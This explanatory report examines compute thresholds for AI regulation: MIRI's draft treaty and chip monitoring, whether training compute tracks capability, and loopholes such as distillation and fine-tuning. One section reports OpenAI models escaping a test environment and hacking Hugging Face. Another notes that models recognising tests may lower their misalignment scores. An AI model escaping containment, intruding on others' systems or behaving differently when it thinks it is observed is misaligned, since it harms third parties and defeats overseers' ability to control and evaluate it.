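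The threshold was also set at sixteen H100s because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned them. A lower threshold would affect more people and be even harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues say that eight chips might prove necessary.

Someone could try to get around the threshold by linking small clusters, since about 20 groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 operations in 90 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same job or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is beyond an ordinary home connection. A cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, because more memory would make it easier to train across separate sites.

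It takes far fewer newer chips to exceed the threshold. Four of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips exceed it in 16-bit speed, and two exceed it on the performance score from US export rules, which the draft also uses. The draft would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because data centres that use them are easier to hide.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which together draw at most about 20 kilowatts. MIRI concedes that officials probably couldn't monitor clusters of this size reliably.

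### Registers, declared sites and inspectors

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold and send a register to a new international technical body. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, as well as how they were connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

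Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them at declared sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where it was, with cameras and inspectors added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined requires such a move. Moving the chips is a reasonable answer to the high cost of inspecting small sites, since inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

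Somebody has to find the chips first. An appendix to the draft sets out this timetable:

| Time after the treaty takes effect | Clusters that authorities should have under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100s |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

The last row conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text, and two years seems more realistic. Investigators would start with manufacturers' sales records, then interview technicians and follow up tips from whistleblowers. Governments could also buy chips or offer owners cheap electricity at the declared sites.

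For any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to show officials all the code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques on an approved list, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done illegal research.

The draft bans research into better training methods because its compute limits depend on that ban. Scher and colleagues argue that if algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

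### Which tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. Those most needed for a treaty were the least developed.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales records and cloud billing records | An international register and a cheap, secure identifier for each chip |
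| Recognising training from power and network use | Software that did so with 95% accuracy when owners cooperated | Tests against owners who disguise their work |
| Counting operations on the chip | Counters on the H100, designed for debugging | Protection against tampering |
| Chips that stop without a valid licence | Detailed designs | Working prototypes secure enough for a treaty |

One licensing design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would disable essential functions once the licensed amount of computing ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so chip space is not the obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have them. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough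 chips would not have them before late 2031.

Aguirre is more optimistic and thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. One use would be checking a chip's location. A station sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the station. Both assessments could be right, because a system that works with a cooperative company may fail against a government determined to cheat.

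Until secure hardware is available, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If these can't show what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. Switching them off needs no new technology, but it could stop a hospital's or a bank's legitimate work.

### The burden on owners and researchers

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power to run 50 to 100 H100s. Many of these sites hold no AI chips, but inspectors might have to visit them to confirm that. If a visit cost $20,000, one round of 30,000 sites would cost $600 million, about the price of 80 to 120 Rubin racks, which governments could afford. Sites missing from every list are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Aguirre's proposal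 nor Al Ramiah and colleagues' includes a method of finding them.

The monitoring threshold is the bigger burden for universities and small firms. A run of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour, so sending two inspectors could easily cost more than the training. All eight small models that the European Commission used to set its 10^23 figure would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and ordinary work below 10^22 would need no permission. These provisions help people who apply AI to a particular problem but do little for a computer science department that studies better training methods, because the draft would restrict that research and forbid anyone to teach or publish whatever the technical body prohibited.

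Privacy is a serious problem too, since foreign inspectors would see training data that might include health records or trade secrets. The MIRI draft would have officials supervise and log the inspectors' access, and it would forbid inspectors to take data away. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. Aguirre's version is less intrusive, because chips would report how much computing they did without revealing the data or the model. But that wouldn't show whether a run used a forbidden technique, and enforcing the MIRI draft depends on that information.

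Monitoring would probably have to go further now than Scher and colleagues planned. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable of speeding up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI agents have since taken on a growing share of that research, so inspectors would also need to know what models were doing in everyday use. Scher and colleagues expected this kind of monitoring to be more invasive.

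They also admit that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that without these powers, superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon, but a reader who doubts this would have to accept definite surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arise.

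### Whether governments would agree

The proposed ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's, and crossing those thresholds only adds legal duties. One commenter on MIRI's post warned that governments would dismiss the ban for that reason. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will didn't exist in 2025, and suggest starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. They think leaders would go further if they understood the risk.

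Some countries might still refuse to join. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect most attempts to build superintelligence elsewhere. The draft treaty would deny chips to countries outside it, so joining would be the easiest way to keep using AI. This gives the coalition leverage over countries that import their chips, but much less over China, which is building its own supply chain and so would need its own reasons to want the treaty.

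Another commenter asked what would happen if 10^20 operations were enough for superintelligence. One H100 could perform them in just over a day, so a limit would be impractical to enforce, and the commenter thought governments should plan to avoid needing one. Scher and colleagues hope to stop algorithms from improving while dangerous training still takes many chips. They consider a research ban practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. AI agents weaken that argument, because a capable enough model would let people without those skills do the research, and the authorities would not know to watch them.

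## Whether training compute still identifies the most dangerous models

MIRI's proposed ban above 10^24 operations and California's threshold of 10^26 both depend on training compute being a useful guide to how dangerous a model is. The evidence for this was good until about 2024. Since then, developers have found other ways to make models more capable, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models fall below California's threshold.

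### How closely capability follows compute

Developers first "pretrain" a language model to predict text, and they track its progress by its loss. The lower the loss, the better the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a developer keeps the same method and scales up the model and its data together, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that the exponent b was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The curve is regular enough for developers to forecast the loss of a very large model from a series of small ones.

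Models have gained new abilities as their loss fell. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and that GPT-4 could reason productively through a problem in steps at about 0.91. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession.

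Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows, but compute is a poor predictor of when a model will learn a particular dangerous skill. A legislature that sets a threshold at 10^26 operations does so without knowing what a model trained with that much compute will be able to do.

Compute also helps to explain which companies lead. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. An executive talking to investors has a reason to blame a shortage of equipment, but American developers' spending on chips suggests that they agree with Liang. But companies also use their chips to run experiments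 and serve customers, so a company may need an enormous number of chips to invent a model that it can then train with relatively few operations.

### What reinforcement learning changed

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve scientific problems and work as an assistant. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared models by their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the OpenAI models he compared.

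| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 and o3 reason at length before answering. Both scored higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

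A limit on operations could easily have led to the same mistake, because GPT-4.5 got its low loss from a very large pretraining run. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Researchers had also found ways to improve models with less compute.

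Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold, and the EU counts it too. But both give every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raises the total by only 10%, even if it takes the model from mediocre programming to expert hacking.

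The effect on progress seems to have been large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the improvement came after pretraining. The comparison may be inexact because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between those models.

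*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as that approach might be "hitting a wall". The approach has not stalled. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which the company credits mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. Caputo's warning about the laws has proved more accurate. Erben and colleagues, who defend compute thresholds, also say the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, though they still consider training compute the best available measure before a model's release.

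A very capable model may still behave well, so capability is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Anthropic's automated tests gave its smaller Haiku 5.5 a misalignment score of 3.19 and its larger Fable 5.2 a score of 2.67, where higher scores mean worse behaviour. Taken at face value, the larger model is safer. Kaplan cautions that Anthropic's models have become better at recognising tests, so a lower score may partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested.

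### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and some with far less. These models included some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress and said outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed.

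They had some reason to, because fourfold yearly growth since GPT-4 would have taken the largest runs to about 10^27 operations, more than ten times what most of these Claude models used. Anthropic was not short of chips either. The chips that Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days at 40% utilisation.

McCandlish didn't give a total for any model or name the ones below the threshold. "Most" also allows for exceptions, which could include the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26.

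It is also unclear what else Anthropic counted. The EU's rules require developers to include the compute used to generate private training data, which can be several times the compute used to train on that data. Whether a Claude model exceeds 10^26 could therefore depend on the counting method.

The disclosure gives competitors some information about how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, which McCandlish acknowledged as a drawback. It may also help Anthropic appeal to investors by suggesting that it can build leading models cheaply. The company plans to sell shares to the public this month, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic isn't using the figure to argue for an exemption. It has favoured a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, and McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most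 developers because he believes the company gets more from each operation than they do.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework. But National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the duty to publish a report before release applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release the most capable model in the world without that report if training took 9 × 10^25 operations. The EU's presumption would still cover that model because its threshold is 10^25.

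### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law, SB 53, didn't apply. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which was vetoed, said settling for SB 53 was a mistake.

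McCandlish says the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the threshold of 10^26 operations. This is plausible even though OpenAI is one of the largest developers, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. A company can qualify as a frontier developer because of one model and have an accident with another that is below the threshold.

But moving the threshold might not have been enough, because the definition of a critical safety incident could exclude a break-in at another company that injures nobody, however much compute the model used. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but such a break-in might involve neither.

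The plan that California's government published in November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would deal with the second gap. As Wiblin describes it, developers would have to report every loss of control, even if nobody was injured, usually within two days instead of 15. The plan's effect on the first gap depends on which companies the legislature covers. The Governor's press release promises baseline standards for all AI companies, while Wiblin describes minimum standards for every large frontier company. If lawmakers kept 10^26 as the threshold for a frontier model, faster reporting would not apply to models below it.

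Other laws still apply to such incidents. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin. A lawsuit can punish a company afterwards, but SB 53 was meant to ensure that officials learned about dangerous models before the models did damage.

### More models rise above a fixed line

As companies buy more chips, training runs that were once exceptional become ordinary. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models this would bring above each threshold. They worked in four steps:

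1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year and a detailed study of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. Giving the second figure three times the weight produced about 4.1-fold.
2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They assumed that the largest run each year would use between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
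4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90% of it.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The laws wouldn't cover some of these models, for instance because their developers offer them only in China. The forecast could also miss models, since it relies on a database of "notable" ones and ignores companies that modify someone else's model.

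Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to doubt the forecast for 10^26. In a year, the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic could perform about 1.5 × 10^28 operations. If 40% of that went to released models and each used less than 10^26, Anthropic would have to release at least 60 models a year. It releases far fewer, so either a few very large models account for most of the compute or, more probably, Anthropic spends a much smaller share on final training runs than the forecast assumes. If other leading developers do the same, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected, even while capabilities improve faster.

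### Strong models sink below it

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach last year's capabilities with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that MIRI assumes.

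At a steady rate, the time it takes for a capability to move from one threshold to another is

years = log(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ log(yearly fall)

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). That time is quite different at the slowest and fastest rates in Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 |
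|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold (twice the speed of 3-fold) | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |

Epoch AI's estimate is based on how well models up to 2023 predict text, so it doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning, and the current rate may well be higher. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

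METR's figure measures progress in capability, which can come from more compute as well as better algorithms. The table's last row shows what would happen if algorithmic efficiency had also improved twice as fast. Two years' progress would then take one year, so a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed would become ninefold. Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods that became available in 2026 bring a smaller saving, about threefold.

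A training run that uses a tenth of the compute is also harder to find. On H100s, a 90-day run would draw about 6 megawatts instead of 60, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

### Capability added after training

Developers and users can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute when it runs, known as inference compute. The model can reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, or work as an agent that uses tools and checks its own results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US executive order attached any duty to inference compute.

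At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes

2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 operations.

If a user has the same model work on one problem for a million tokens and repeats this 1,000 times, the total is 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a million times the compute used for a 1,000-token answer. The model may solve problems that it would almost never solve in a short answer, but its training compute hasn't changed. A single H100 could do this work in about six days at 40% utilisation, and 32 of them could do it in a few hours.

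Ansari suggests that extra inference could let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take a model trained with 10^26. The figures are illustrative, and the gain is probably smaller for some tasks. Using inference to make more attempts helps most when the user can recognise a success, such as a program that breaks into a computer, and less when the task calls for a judgement that nobody can check quickly.

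Whether the laws count inference compute depends on how the output is used. The EU counts the compute that produced a model's answers if a developer uses them as private training data for another model, but not if a customer uses them to plan an attack. Adding customers' inference to the total wouldn't help much, because a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users would soon exceed any threshold, while a criminal's 1,000 attempts would add very little to it.

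Regulators could instead monitor how people use models. Ansari assessed 20 tools for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial products. The tools work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a capable government running a model itself. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it.

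### Whether a different line would solve the problem

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the problem is an outdated number, which lawmakers should lower or revise regularly. How well this works depends on the threshold's purpose.

A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability has to keep falling. If it falls threefold a year while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold, the ratio between them grows twelvefold a year. Kumar and Manning estimate that developers will release 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, and their method implies a similar number for each factor of ten below that. A threshold that covered about 15 new models a year at the start would therefore cover more than 60 a year three years later. The actual number would probably be higher, since their database leaves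 out many smaller models.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would continue to cover about 15 models a year, within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. But if one of Anthropic's competitors trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and exclude most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The rule would select the models trained with the most compute, which used to be nearly the same as the most capable models.

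Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would be a clear improvement for now. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today would stay above that threshold for about a year and a half. If the law also kept a revenue or spending condition, it would still apply to few companies. But as more models pass 10^25, that condition would largely determine who is covered, which is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company.

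California would also have to revise its compute threshold more often than its law easily allows. Orrick presents the state's annual review as a protection against scope creep, in which growing compute brings too many developers under the law. The first review, due by 1 January, now also has to address the risk that the law covers too few.

The disclosure weakens the broader case for monitoring concentrated compute less. Anthropic trained its models with a small part of a very large, easily attributed supply of chips. A regulator that started with the companies using hundreds of thousands of chips, and then examined all their leading models, would have found every Claude model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The regulator would still miss a small company that copied those models a year later.

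Critics who prefer capability tests can point to o3 and GPT-4.5, which tests ranked correctly and pretraining compute did not. McCandlish now partly agrees with them, arguing that regulation should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A low compute threshold would still be an easy way to choose which models to test.

The evidence gives MIRI more reason to worry about small clusters but makes its remedy harder to carry out. backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and singles out a proposal called Plan A. Under that plan, developers would publish their better algorithms, on the assumption that authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to make them dangerous. If efficiency improves faster than monitoring spreads, publication would help people running unmonitored clusters.

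Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 saved a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. Doing that secretly in 90 days would require hiding about 32,500 H100s or their equivalent. MIRI's proposed ban begins at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of what the training would take, so the disclosure doesn't show that the limit is already too high. If the compute needed to train such a model fell threefold each year, it would reach the limit in about four years. If it fell ninefold, it would take about two. MIRI's draft would therefore depend on the success of its ban on algorithmic research. Anthropic's figures suggest that this research is advancing quickly inside companies that already have AI to help with it.

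## How models can stay below a legal threshold

A model can fall below a threshold because its training took few operations, or because the law doesn't count some of the operations used to make it. Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of its recent progress, and most of this year's Claude models are below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Another company could get the same result by choosing techniques whose compute doesn't count, and outsiders looking at the finished model would struggle to tell which reason applied.

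A developer is avoiding the threshold, rather than just being efficient, if it would have acted differently without the law. A small model that learned from a large one is cheaper to run, so most developers who train one have a good commercial reason. Giving away a valuable dataset just to lower a compute total makes much less business sense. Some cases fall in between. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to use techniques that score low on it, so a threshold can steer research even if no one is trying to evade it.

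The table covers the main routes.

| Route | What the EU counts | What California and New York count | Is the gap open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training another developer's model further | The modifier takes on duties if it adds more than a third of the original compute | The original run and the developer's modifications | Partly in the EU, unclear in the states |
| Distillation | The student's training and private data generation, but not the teacher's training | The student's training | Yes |
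| Merging models into one | The training of all of them | No specific rule | No in the EU, unclear in the states |
| Running separate models together | Each model separately | Each model separately | Yes |
| Dividing work among affiliates | Work done on the provider's behalf | Compute per model, but revenue for the whole group | Mostly closed |
| Artificial training data | Private data, including discarded samples | No specific rule | Narrow in the EU, wide in the states |
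| Failed runs | Only work that feeds into the final model | No specific rule | Small |
| Choosing a favourable estimate | Any method the developer believes accurate to within 30% | No stated margin | Yes, close to the threshold |

Illinois has the same threshold and revenue test from January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to the other two states', according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois therefore probably counts the same stages of training, so what follows about the other states' counts should mostly apply there too.

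### Building on another developer's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its "provider", the party with the legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose two companies download the model and continue training all its parameters on new text.

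| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 4 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original compute | 26% | 38% |
| Result | Not a provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

Company B has to notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks, although its technical documentation only has to cover the modification. Company A has none of these duties, even though it trained a new model with nearly enough compute to reach the EU's threshold.

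A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute must use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Both companies would exceed it, so not knowing the original compute wouldn't have helped Company A.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of additional text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. One reason is that the most effective changes can take little compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason. That is a quarter of the compute used for the rest of the training, so another company could have done the same to DeepSeek's base model and stayed below the threshold. The Commission could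 still find such a change significant, because the fraction is only indicative, but a company that had relied on the published number would have a reasonable complaint.

The EU's rules have another gap just below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, or 32% more. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the original parameters counts toward the new model's total, which is therefore 1.19 × 10^25. But the first company never passed 10^25, and the second added too little to count as a provider under the one-third test. It appears that nobody would have to notify the Commission, which would need to discover the model and intervene itself.

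New York's amended text, published by the New York State Senate, counts the same stages of training as California's, including modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Neither definition makes clear what happens when the original run was someone else's:

- If the original run counts, a start-up that spends $1,000 fine-tuning a downloaded model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model.
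- If only the start-up's own work counts, it could add 9 × 10^25 operations to another company's model of the same size and stay below the threshold.

Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes a model counts as one. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a clearer rule. Under the bill, a covered model would have become a new covered model once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. That is close to the EU's threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute if the original took 10^26 operations, but if it took 10^27, the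 EU's test would allow about 11 times as much modification.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens of private training data. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
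|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Generating the data | 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion | 1 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |

The teacher exceeds every threshold in force. The student's total under the EU's rules is 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold of 10^25, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. In California and New York, the student's total is between 3 and 4 × 10^24, depending on whether the compute used to generate the data counts. No state counts the teacher's training compute, assuming Illinois follows California and New York.

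The EU's rule on discarded samples could change the result. If the teacher generated ten tokens for each one the developer kept, producing the data would take 10^25 operations and the student's total would be 1.3 × 10^25.

The student in the example would have been close to the $5 million limit for distilled models in New York's original RAISE Act, since at $2 an hour that sum buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on H100s. The original act covered a student model because its abilities came from the teacher, but didn't add the teacher's compute to the student's. The amended act dropped the provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

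There are good reasons not to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. A tiny phone model would count as a frontier model if it had learned from one. Erben and colleagues also note that nobody can say how much a teacher's training contributes to the quality of the data it generates. They mention one public dataset built with 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. New York's cost limit was a better compromise than counting all of the teacher's compute or none of it, because it would have excluded students that were cheap to train and covered expensive ones.

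In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a company that keeps its teacher model out of the EU and sells only the student model there. Harned notes that the EU can also classify models by their capabilities, which limits this strategy. The Commission's later guidelines may limit it further, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product. In California, training the teacher makes a company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. The legal gap is therefore widest when the teacher and student belong to different companies.

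In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

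A developer that is short of chips has plenty of reason to distil even without a legal threshold. If it sold the student model in Europe, its compute total would leave out the training of the American teacher model. It would also struggle to estimate the compute used to generate the data, because it wouldn't know the size of a closed teacher model.

### Dividing work among models or companies

Developers can merge several models by averaging or combining their parameters. The EU adds up the compute used to train all of them, so a merger of ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest model when developers join existing models as specialised parts of a bigger one, because the combination usually gains less ability than the total compute suggests. They conceded that a developer could then hide compute by joining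 one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The EU's rule overstates the abilities of some merged models, but it prevents developers from hiding compute this way.

The laws would count each model's compute separately, even when several models work together. Harned cites an experiment in which researchers passed answers among six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat quality. Each model had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute in such cases, because they think a group of models rarely has abilities that none of its members has. One chat test isn't strong evidence against their view, but it shows that a combination of models can perform better than the individual models.

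Dividing a company is less likely to work. New York and California add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Illinois does too, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news outlet on state and local government. A parent company with $2 billion in revenue can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. But an affiliate is generally a company under common control, so a start-up with a wealthy minority investor would probably have only the lighter duties.

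Affiliated companies might also divide the training, with one building a model and another fine-tuning it. The EU treats work done on the provider's behalf as part of the same model, so the second company's operations would normally count toward the threshold. Two independent companies could still use the gap described above. Lawmakers could forbid companies from dividing work to avoid a threshold, as US law forbids splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements, but enforcers would have to prove that this was the purpose.

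### Data, failed runs and favourable estimates

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 6 × 10^24 to generate private data for it. Under EU rules, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer publishes the data, the total drops to 5 × 10^24, although the model is the same. The Commission excludes public generated data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. Publishing would give competitors the data for free, so few companies are likely to publish just to avoid the duties. A developer in California or New York wouldn't need to publish, because those states' definitions don't mention generated data.

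The EU's rule still applies when a developer buys private data, but the developer may not know how many samples the seller threw away. Two developers with identical models and data could then report quite different compute totals.

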